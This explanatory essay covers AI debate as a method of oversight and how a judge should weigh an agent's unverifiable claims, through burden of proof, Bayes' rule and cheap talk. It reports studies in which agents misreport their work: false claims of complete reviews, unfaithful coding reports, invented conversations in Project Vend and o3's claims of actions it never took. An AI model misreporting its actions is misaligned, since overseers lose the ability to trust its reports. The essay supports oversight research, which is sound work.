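# Burden of proof for claims no one can check in debates over AI agents' actions

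## Debates over an agent's actions and the judge's problem

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who has not seen what they saw, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so the judge only has to follow the argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly.

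Much of the research since then concerns questions whose answers someone can look up or compute. But an AI agent, a system that takes actions in software or the physical world, may defend what it did or wants to do by citing something only it witnessed, such as a phone call, a camera view, or a file that no longer exists. Such a claim is unverifiable if neither the judge nor anyone the judge can call on can check it when the decision is due. (A claim that someone could check but has not is merely unverified, and should be checked.) The judge must still decide, and needs a rule for doing so. Courts have long had such rules, known as burden of proof.

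### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

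The judge follows a simple instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." During training, the judge's verdict is the reward. After training, the system can stop at the second step and just answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering every merit of both places. Each side picks the reply that most weakens the other's case, and if both play well, that line is evidence of how the other lines would have gone. Similarly, in Go, a novice cannot evaluate a professional's moves but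 can count the score at the end.

Counting primes shows how far a debate can narrow a dispute. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number *x*. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for the lower half, which together imply a figure for the upper half. If her overall total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. If *x* is about 2^n, the dispute shrinks to a single number after roughly *n* rounds, and the judge tests whether it is prime. More generally, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

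Whether debate works outside the mathematics depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, using as the judge a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if it did not.

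The gains have been smaller with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had AI debaters argue over little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve it. Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. These experiments bear only indirectly on the agent and its phone call, because the pixels were genuine and the scientific facts were on public record.

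### From answers to actions

Debates can be about actions as well as answers. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method, describes debate as asking an AI to point out flaws in any proposed action, and mentions agents that work in computer security or coordinate large numbers of industrial robots.

Irving and colleagues call for one debate per action, each with its own winner, when a system acts on its surroundings. A robot cannot work out its second action until it has taken the first, so a single debate at the start cannot cover the whole sequence. Irving and colleagues do not dwell on how the world changes between debates. Something visible when the agent took its third action may be gone by the time the judge considers the fourth, and a debate over past actions can draw only on surviving records.

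An agent's claims can become impossible to check even in a setting designed for safety. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an agent that carries out AI research inside an offline datacentre. It works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The paper proposes training the agent through debate to be honest, so that it doesn't sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. One key assumption is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. The reset is a sensible precaution because it limits how far an agent can coordinate its actions over time. But unless someone keeps a copy, it also erases everything the agent saw and left out of its paper. If the agent later explains that it dropped an experiment because the machine was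 returning corrupt data, there may be no machine state left to examine.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

Some questions involve more material than any judge could read, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph or the whole internet. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of it as they argue, but note that "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". In their example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever shows the coin. Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and neither can add anything that would help the judge. Lying is then no harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who picks at random lets the liar win half the time, and one who goes by the debaters' manner may do worse.

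Besides giving the judge facts, the option to reveal evidence that is guaranteed to be genuine constrains every statement the evidence could test, even if no one reveals it. Another of OpenAI's games shows how this works. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge does not. The players may say anything, true or false, but each can reveal one pixel, which is certain to be real. Suppose Alice says that a certain spot is green. If that is false, Bob can reveal the spot and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he effectively concedes that she is right. OpenAI reported that the honest player tended to win in informal play.

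Bob's threat works because he knows what the picture shows and can prove it by pointing to a pixel. Without that proof, the judge would have no more reason to believe his denial than Alice's assertion. If they argue about a phone call that only Alice heard, Bob doesn't know what was said and has no proof to show the judge.

Later theory has made debate more efficient but still relies on a direct check at the end. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a research agent, Alice again, whose statistical assumption stands if most of the published papers in a field support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If there is no majority, she has wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers (two thirds minus one half), which is at least a quarter of those she relies on. Bob can therefore pick one of her supporting papers at random, without reading the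 whole literature, and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding one she has wrongly counted. Repeating the debate pushes that chance towards certainty. The procedure still ends with a human judge evaluating the last remaining sub-claim directly, which requires access to the paper.

The theorists represent that last step as a query to an oracle, a black box that returns answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a 2024 protocol in which the oracle can stand for human judgment, search results, sensor observations or the output of other software. One debater states how likely a query is to come back "yes". If the opponent objects, the judge puts the same query to the oracle many times, independently, and the first debater loses if the average is too far from the stated figure. The judge cannot do this for an event that happened once and left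 no trace. A thermometer in a cold room can be read repeatedly for the temperature now, but not for the temperature on a night last week, unless somebody kept the readings.

### Burden and standard of proof

When a question is too hard to settle, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. This works well for a question about a hidden coin, but it helps little when the question is whether to destroy a lorryload of food, because the food will be either destroyed or kept whatever the debaters admit.

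Courts are in the same position. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann wrote that where the law requires proof of a fact, there "is no room for a finding that it might have happened." The tribunal must treat the fact as either having happened or not having happened, and if it remains in doubt, the burden of proof determines which.

The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes a legal dictionary whose definition also covers cases with no evidence. The American case *Schaffer v. Weast* (O'Connor, 2005) shows how much can depend on the rule. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities rejected the schooling their district offered and asked it to pay for a private school. A hearing judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden,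 and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same hearing judge found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden back on the parents, as the side seeking relief. O'Connor remarked that very few cases will be so evenly balanced. That may well be true of hearings with files and expert witnesses, but a judge who has only one debater's word against another's should expect to be left in doubt more often.

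The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be for the side with the burden to win. Courts rarely put numbers on it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the usual numerical readings: above 0.5 for "preponderance of the evidence" in ordinary civil cases, around 0.75 to 0.8 for "clear and convincing evidence", and about 0.95 for "beyond a reasonable doubt". At the lowest standard, who bears the burden matters only in an exact tie. At 0.95 it matters a great deal, because the side with the burden loses even if its claim is 90% likely to be true. Kaplow (2012) observes in *Burden of Proof* that the strictness of the standard determines how errors are divided between wrongly imposing liability and wrongly withholding it. For an agent's proposal, the corresponding errors are approving a harmful action and blocking a needed one.

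The definition above describes the burden of persuasion. Lawyers also use "burden of proof" for the burden of production, which is the duty to introduce evidence or lose by default. Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) uses the term mainly in this second sense, so a plaintiff who bears the burden loses if nobody introduces evidence that the event occurred. The burden of production is much easier to meet than the burden of persuasion. Some formulations require only a "scintilla of evidence", according to *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. The two burdens can also fall on different parties. According to the legal summary *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defence in some jurisdictions has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution then has to disprove it.

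An agent with an unverifiable claim can meet one of these duties and fail the other. Its own account of a phone call may be enough to put the matter before the judge but not enough to win. If the judge insists on a recording, the claim fails at the production stage, before anyone considers how believable it is. When no recording exists, this requirement is hard on an honest debater, meaning one that asserts only what it has grounds to believe.

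### The cold-store case

In an invented case, an AI agent at a cold store proposes destroying a shipment of food that it says has spoilt. A second debater argues for selling the shipment, and the judge has to choose.

The agent gives three grounds. It says the night manager told it by phone that the door had stood open, but nobody recorded the call. It says its camera showed frost that had thawed, but the camera wasn't saving pictures. It also cites a temperature log that the system has since overwritten. The judge can check none of this when the decision is due, and an agent that had made it all up could give the same account.

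Before hearing either side, the judge has reason to put the chance that the food has spoilt at 10%. Mistakes are costly in both directions, but not equally so:

| Decision | If the food is spoilt | If the food is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | No loss | $40,000 loss |
| Sell it | $200,000 loss | No loss |

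## What makes a claim impossible to check, and how often agents misreport

Whether anyone can check a claim depends on the judge's circumstances as well as on the claim itself. The cold-store case assumes that nobody can reach the night manager before the judge has to decide, which makes the claim about the phone call impossible to check. If the judge could ring the manager in time, the claim would only be unverified, and the judge should ring.

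### What counts as unverifiable

A claim counts as unverifiable only if it is factual and nobody available to the judge can check it in time. Checking a claim means getting evidence about it that the debater making the claim did not write and could not have altered. Reading the agent's own notes of its story is therefore not a check, and neither is asking the agent to repeat the story, although a second telling may expose a contradiction.

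The word "factual" excludes forecasts and value judgments. Whether the manager said that the door had stood open is a factual question, but no witness could settle how much risk a business ought to take with doubtful food. The deadline matters because a claim that can't be checked on Monday night may be easy to check on Tuesday, when the manager is back at work. The judge's helpers also matter, because a technician on site can check things the judge can't check through a chat window.

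Some claims can be partly checked. In a slightly different case, phone records might show that the manager called at 2 a.m. and talked for three minutes. That would rule out an invented call without showing what the manager said. A judge should check whatever part it can before applying any special rule to the rest.

Claims that could be checked but haven't been are much more common in practice than claims no one can check. When a coding agent, which writes and edits software, reports that it has run the tests, the developer can usually check the log, but many developers read only the agent's summary. A judge who has seen only the summary doesn't need a burden of proof yet, because someone can still open the log.

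A check may be possible but cost more than it is worth. Suppose the cold-store judge, before hearing either side, puts the chance that the food has spoilt at 10%. Selling has an expected loss of $20,000 (10% of $200,000), and destroying has an expected loss of $36,000 (90% of $40,000). The judge would sell, and even a test that was always right would save only $20,000 on average. If the test costs $25,000, the judge should do without it. But a judge facing many claims that are expensive to check can check a few at random and penalise the liars, which gives every debater a reason to be truthful. Li and colleagues' procedure, in which the opponent samples one supporting paper out of many, works in a similar way. Random checks don't deter a debater from lying about a claim it knows the judge can never pick.

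When an argument is too long for the judge to follow, debaters can solve the problem by narrowing the dispute, as in the prime-counting game. But narrowing does not help with the phone call. The second debater could ask which half of the conversation contained the remark about the door, and then which sentence, but the judge would be no more able to check that sentence than the whole call.

### Conversations, observations and lost data

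The agent's three grounds are all unverifiable, but they differ in who else might know the truth and in what might have survived.

A private conversation has at least one other witness, the person at the other end, who may be out of reach, have forgotten what was said, or have a motive to deny it. A night manager who left the door open, for example, might not want to admit it. The conversation leaves no trace unless someone records it, though the manager may have acted on it, for instance by calling a repair firm. An agent can often keep a record with little effort by holding the conversation in writing, or by sending the other person a summary and asking for a reply. Recording a voice call can be harder because some places require everyone on the line to consent by law.

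An agent may be the only witness to a physical observation, and whether the observation leaves a trace depends on the thing observed. A cracked door seal will still be cracked tomorrow, but frost melts and the water dries, so inspecting the store later can't show whether the frost was there. The agent could have kept a picture if it had been able to make the camera save one.

A picture or a log helps verify an agent's claim only if the agent does not control what goes into it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) distinguish the plans and reports an agent writes from the log of its actions, which the surrounding software records as the agent works. A note in the agent's own files that it saw frost at 3 a.m. is still a report, even if the agent wrote it at the time, whereas a frame that the camera system stored automatically is much closer to a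 log.

Expired data differ from both because the claim was once checkable. Until the cold store's system overwrote the temperature log, anyone with access could have read it, and a copy may survive in a backup or in an alert the system sent to someone's phone. If the agent knew the relevant lines were about to disappear, it could have copied them in a moment. Sometimes the agent can't prevent the loss, as in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical offline datacentre, which the developers reset after each job. Whether a judge should hold a missing record against the agent depends partly on whether the agent knew the record would disappear and could have saved it.

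Data can go missing even where the software logs nearly everything. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 395 claims that developers challenged and the agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of the claims (14%), the researchers had session transcripts but could not establish from the records what state the work had been in at the time, though these claims were probably easy to check on the day the agents made them. The researchers could not restore the original computing environments, and code, images or other information was sometimes missing.

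Showing that something did not happen takes more complete records than showing that it did. One picture can show that frost had thawed, but to show that nobody opened the door all night, the judge needs a record that covers the whole night and would have registered every opening. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, for example, count a coding agent's statement that it left a file alone as supported only if no entry in the log involves that file.

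### Whether the other debater saw it

A judge may be unable to check a claim even when the opposing debater knows whether it is true. Suppose the second debater had been watching the same camera feed. It would know whether the claim about the frost was true, so it could contradict the agent and give a detailed rival account. But the claim would still be unverifiable to the judge, who would have only the word of two interested parties.

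The second debater's denial alone would be weak evidence, since a debater willing to lie would deny the frost whether or not it had been there. If the judge trusted the denial, an honest agent could lose to a flat contradiction. A concession is stronger evidence, since the second debater gains nothing by admitting a damaging fact. If it had watched the feed and accepted that the frost had thawed, the judge would have good reason to believe it.

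The phone call is different because the second debater did not hear it. That debater can say that the agent's story is implausible or conflicts with something else the agent has said, but it cannot supply what the agent left out. Its failure to dispute the agent's account is therefore very weak evidence that the account is true.

*Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI auditor had to work out at which link in a chain of agents something had originated. The auditor read either the agents' reports or the raw documentation. When the reports included the right answer among their proposals, the auditor did about as well from them as from the documentation. When they did not, it found the answer from the reports in only 4.1% of cases for one set of agents and 8.7% for another, compared with 60.3% and 69.4% from the documentation. These cases were not randomised,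 since they depended on what the agents wrote, so other differences may account for part of the gap. But it is hard to see how any auditor could reliably recover a fact that appears nowhere in its material, and a debater who did not hear the call has the same problem.

### How often agents misreport their own work

Agents misreport their own actions often enough that a judge can't safely take most unverifiable claims at face value. The most detailed evidence comes from OverclaimBench, a test in which agents review a large set of files and then report on the review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five jobs. Three concerned code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. The other two were vetting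 a collection of mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a plan.

The sets contained between 100 and 519 files, each set small enough for every model to take in at once. The instructions asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to lie. Twelve models were tested, eight of them in their makers' own command-line tools. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

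A program then checked each run's transcript for the files that had reached the agent. The rule was generous, since a file counted if the transcript contained even one line found in no other file. An AI judge compared the resulting list with the agent's report, without considering the agent's intentions.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
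| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

The review was incomplete in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those the report was misleading, either because it claimed full coverage or because it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents explicitly claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of incomplete runs. A judge deciding how much weight to give that claim needs this narrower figure, because it measures how often agents make the claim when it is false.

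Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. More capable agents did not report more honestly when they had left files unread. In a second experiment, with six models and 1,200 runs, requiring agents to share the work with subagents raised the average proportion of files covered from 86.9% to 97.3%, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

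These rates probably overstate how often agents misreport ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because smaller and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, and they warn against applying the figures to all agents' tasks.

Yang and colleagues instead studied everyday work, using a random sample of 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. After removing unsuitable ones, they had 435 work reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of these (37.24%), and three or more in 57. They counted as unfaithful both false claims and claims that go beyond what the records establish, which might still be true, but they did not count claims that the records could not settle. The developers had agreed to share their sessions publicly,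 so they may not be typical.

Yang and colleagues classified the 339 admitted claims that they could resolve, and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one session the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the result to the wrong place. In another it reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the old version. Only 13 of the 339 misreported whether or when an action had taken place, or what it had changed.

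If that pattern carries over to the cold store, the agent is more likely to have exaggerated a phone call than to have invented one. The manager may have phoned and said that the door *might* have been open, and the agent may have dropped the "might". The exaggeration would be harder to expose than an invention, because even a record of the call's time and length would be consistent with the agent's account.

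Two other studies counted what users complained about. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 episodes, across 20,574 sessions, in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate reports of the agent's own work. That share grew over time, even though the overall rate of episodes fell. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to define 23 kinds of failure. Of 6,623 reported failures, the agent misreported what it had done in 10.3%, and misreported the state of its surroundings in a further 3.2%, such as by saying that a service was running when it was not. The agent's claims about the frost and the temperature are closest to this second category.

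Both percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how likely a given report is to be false. They also leave out failures that users didn't notice. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of failure, the users tended to expect the more serious ones to be harder to spot. They rated misreported actions as both severe and hard to notice.

An AI judge may miss false claims even when it has the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether agents' claims matched their logs, and compared its verdicts with a person's on 99 claims. The person found 63 of the claims unsupported, and the model accepted 37 of those 63. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how often agents make false claims. A purpose-built detector from Yang and colleagues did better, catching about 87% of the unfaithful claims.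 It used the newer model GPT-6 Astra and guidance about common kinds of misreporting. Both systems compared claims with records, so neither could check a claim about an unrecorded call.

Omissions are common too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 coding sessions and found that the agent's final report mentioned only about one action in eleven. Much of this is sensible summarising, but when the log is gone, the judge has no record of the other ten actions and has to rely on the agent's choice of what to mention.

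### Invented conversations and actions

Agents sometimes invent whole events. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent became annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.

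The next morning the agent said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then described in its internal notes a meeting with that team that never happened. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. Anthropic could not say exactly what caused the episode.

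The shopkeeper was easy to catch out because other people could check details of its stories. Andon Labs knew who worked there, and a language model cannot wear a blazer. If the agent had named a real employee and described a plausible call, someone would have had to ask that employee. If the employee had been unavailable, the claim would have been as hard to check as the cold-store agent's. The invented meeting also shows why an agent's own notes should not count as a check. A judge who read the shopkeeper's notes would have found what looked like a record, made at the time, of a meeting that never took place.

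Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agent invented Sarah to gain an advantage, so judges should be careful about treating the lack of a motive as evidence that a claim is true. By the definition used here, an agent that has no grounds for what it asserts is not an honest debater, however sincere it appears. This single episode, involving a model long since surpassed, doesn't show how often this happens.

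In the other well-known case, the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as confirmation that models claim actions they never took. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to training in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. To correct this, it gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The wider problem persisted in the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after making that change. In OverclaimBench, they produced misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

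OpenAI's explanation is especially worrying for unverifiable claims, because a grader who sees only the final report cannot tell whether an agent did something or only convincingly claimed to, and so rewards both. Smyth and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the false claims in OverclaimBench, though they did not test this.

### Why the rate for unverifiable claims is unknown

All these measurements required someone who could find out the truth. Smyth and colleagues had transcripts, Yang and colleagues had tool records, and Anthropic's staff knew their own colleagues. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about unrecorded calls and vanished frost. The 52.8% from OverclaimBench may not apply to them, since the true rate could be higher or lower.

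One reason to expect a higher rate of misreporting when no one can check is that models seem to respond to the chance of a check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared ways of auditing models' reports of the factors behind their answers. Models tended to leave out more of the factors that had mattered when the auditing depended on what they reported than when it did not. The effect in real models supports only the direction of the prediction, not its size. Still, if models slant their reports according to what will be checked, they may slant them more when no check is possible. Smyth and colleagues likewise note that the OverclaimBench figures are a lower bound if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching.

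Selection could raise the rate of lies among uncheckable claims even if agents were no more willing to lie. Suppose 100 agents are defending their actions and 20 of them are lying. The liars all choose stories that nobody can check. Of the 80 honest agents, a quarter happen to rely on uncheckable claims and the rest can produce records. The judge hears 40 uncheckable claims, and half of them are lies, although only a fifth of the agents are lying. Debate encourages this selection because the opponent will attack any false claim it can refute.

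There are also two reasons to expect a lower rate. In OverclaimBench, an agent had to read hundreds of files or admit that it hadn't finished the job to report truthfully. Reporting a phone call accurately takes no more work than reporting it falsely, so an agent has less to gain by misreporting it. In Yang and colleagues' study, misreports mostly overstated success, and a claim about what a camera showed offers less opportunity to do that.

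Agents may also pay little attention to whether they will be caught. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents that had incentives to deceive customers. A customer's initial trust in the agent had little effect on how often the agent lied, but a strong effect on whether the customer detected the lie and whether the lie succeeded. This is only a hint, because trust is different from an absence of records. An agent that describes what it expected to see would make the same mistakes whether or not a camera was recording. Smyth and colleagues observed something like this when models certified a defective proof after restating its faulty step correctly. The models' reports described the usual argument instead of the one in the file.

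Researchers could narrow the uncertainty about how often agents misreport by secretly keeping a record. They might let an agent take a call on a line it thinks is unrecorded, ask it later what the caller said, and compare its answer with the recording. Repeating the test on a line the agent knows is recorded would show whether the prospect of a check makes a difference. Even then, agents that suspected a test might behave better than they would in real use.

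## How much an unverifiable claim is worth as evidence

Nobody knows how often agents lie about unrecorded phone calls, but a judge can work out how much the cold-store agent's story would count as evidence at any given rate of lying. The judge then only has to decide whether the real rate is above or below a cut-off.

### Bayes' rule and the phone call

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Before hearing either side, the judge puts the chance that the food has spoilt at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

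odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the food is spoilt than if it is sound. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability that the food is spoilt. Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that a judge needs only this ratio to rank two pieces of evidence. Unless the judge is already certain, the piece with the higher ratio makes spoilage more probable than the other does, whatever the judge believed beforehand.

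The judge should destroy the food if the evidence of spoilage has a likelihood ratio of at least 1.8. If *p* is the chance of spoilage, selling has an expected loss of $200,000 × *p*, and destroying has an expected loss of $40,000 × (1 − *p*). These losses are equal when *p* is 1/6, or odds of 1:5. Raising the odds from 1:9 to 1:5 means multiplying them by 9/5, or 1.8. The threshold is low because wrongly selling the food costs five times as much as wrongly destroying it.

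The evidence here is the agent's statement that the manager warned it about the door, since the judge never heard the warning itself. Suppose an honest agent reports a warning only if it heard one, which happens 90% of the time when the food is spoilt and 5% of the time when it is sound. (A door can stand open without doing any harm.) A dishonest agent reports a warning every time. If *d* is the share of dishonest agents, then:

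likelihood ratio = (0.9(1 − *d*) + *d*) / (0.05(1 − *d*) + *d*)

The fraction divides the chance of hearing the claim if the food is spoilt by the chance of hearing it if the food is sound.

| Share of dishonest agents | Likelihood ratio | Chance of spoilage after the claim | Average loss if the judge acts on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 67% | $3,800 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 41% | $7,020 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 30% | $10,240 |
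| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | $19,900 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | $36,000 |

The last column shows the average loss over all nights for a judge who destroys the food when the agent reports a warning and sells it otherwise. A judge who always sells loses $20,000 on average, so the claim is worth acting on until about half the agents (50.3%) would make it regardless of what they heard. At that point, agents report a warning on about 53% of the nights when the food is sound. By coincidence, agents in OverclaimBench claimed a complete review in almost exactly the same share of cases where they hadn't done one.

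The first few liars cause most of the drop in the ratio. If one agent in ten is dishonest, the ratio falls from 18 to 6.3. Better-informed honest agents could raise it only to 1/*d*, or 10, even if they reported a warning every time the food was spoilt and never when it was sound.

A judge who is unsure how many agents are dishonest should average the possible shares and calculate the ratio from that average. If *d* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is 0.2, which gives a ratio of 3.8. Averaging the ratios for 0 and 0.4 would give about 10 and make the claim look like far stronger evidence than it is.

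A report of no warning is more informative. Only honest agents make this report, so the number of liars doesn't affect its likelihood ratio, which is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. The report lowers the chance of spoilage to roughly 1%.

The formula gives the same result for an agent that lies and one that sincerely reports a call it has imagined, provided that both would report the warning whatever had happened. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) model a similar case, the bullshitter, as a sender with no information. They show that a receiver can sometimes do better when unsure whether the sender knows anything. Here, if the honest agents' behaviour is fixed, that uncertainty can't help the receiver, because every extra agent that reports a warning regardless brings the ratio closer to 1.

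The cold-store agent also says it saw thawed frost and read a temperature log. The judge should not multiply the ratios for the three claims together, because a dishonest agent can make all three as easily as one. Suppose an honest agent would have each ground 90% of the time when the food is spoilt and 5% of the time when it is sound, independently of the others. If one agent in ten is dishonest, the three claims together have a likelihood ratio of 7.6, only slightly above the 6.3 for the phone call alone. If half the agents are dishonest, the ratio falls from 1.81 to 1.73, and the judge should now sell. It falls because honest agents will often lack one of the three grounds even when the food is spoilt, while dishonest agents claim all three regardless.

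### Why the share of liars is not fixed

So far we have treated *d* as fixed, but in a debate it depends on the judge's rule. Suppose one agent in ten is dishonest and the judge reasonably destroys the food whenever an agent reports a warning. An honest agent arguing for destruction wins only when it hears a warning, which happens on 13.5% of nights (9% when the food is spoilt and 4.5% when it is sound). An agent that always reports a warning wins every night. If the verdict is also the training reward, as in Irving and colleagues' proposal, training will favour the dishonest agent.

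The share of dishonest agents will then rise. Once it passes 50.3%, the judge should stop acting on the claim, and honest agents with real warnings will lose along with the liars. Nothing brings the share back down, because making the claim carries no penalty even when it no longer wins. Crediting the claim only some of the time doesn't solve the problem. An agent still gains by reporting a warning if doing so wins even one in ten of the debates it would otherwise lose.

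The ratio can therefore stay above 1.8 only if about half the agents or more are honest for some reason other than winning this debate. For example, developers may have trained them separately to be honest, or the agents may expect someone to discover the truth later. Whether an unverifiable claim deserves any weight depends on how strong those other reasons are, which the judge cannot measure from the debate itself.

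### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and can send it whether or not it is true, and the receiver cannot check it. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium (where neither can do better by changing strategy alone), the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

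A different shipment shows why the sender uses ranges. Suppose there are twelve pallets, and any number from zero to twelve may have spoilt, with equal probability. The judge wants to destroy exactly the spoilt ones, but the more cautious agent wants to destroy one extra. If the judge believed exact figures, the agent would add one to every report, and the judge would learn to subtract it. The agent can instead report "few" for up to four spoilt pallets and "many" for more than four. The judge then destroys two pallets or eight, the midpoints of the two ranges. When four have spoilt, the agent would like to destroy five, which is equally far from two and eight, so it has no reason to misreport. If fewer have spoilt, exaggerating would lead the judge to destroy more food than even the agent wants.

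The more cautious the agent is, the less useful its message is. If its goal is to destroy two extra pallets, the boundary falls from four to two. If its goal is three extra, the boundary reaches zero, and the judge learns nothing from any message.

In a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, cheap talk is worthless. According to a 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, every equilibrium of such a game gives both sides the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the receiver ignores the message. This is because if the receiver could gain by responding to the message, the sender would lose by sending it.

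Debate is zero-sum only between the two debaters, however, so a debater and the judge can want the same outcome. If the food has spoilt, the agent and the judge both want to destroy it. But this doesn't make the phone call informative, because the agent also wants to win when the food is sound. If some form of words made the judge more likely to destroy the food, the agent would use those words every night, and they would stop carrying information. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) reaches a similar result for a sender who can investigate in secret before speaking and who always gains when the receiver becomes more optimistic. If that sender cannot prove anything better than what the receiver already believed, it can do no better in equilibrium than if it had learnt nothing and stayed silent. In the cold-store case, the judge's estimate therefore stays at 10%, and the judge sells the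 food.

These results assume cheap talk, in which the sender loses nothing by lying. That assumption fails for an agent with a real aversion to lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between cheap talk and the opposite assumption, that a sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

### When the judge can check the evidence

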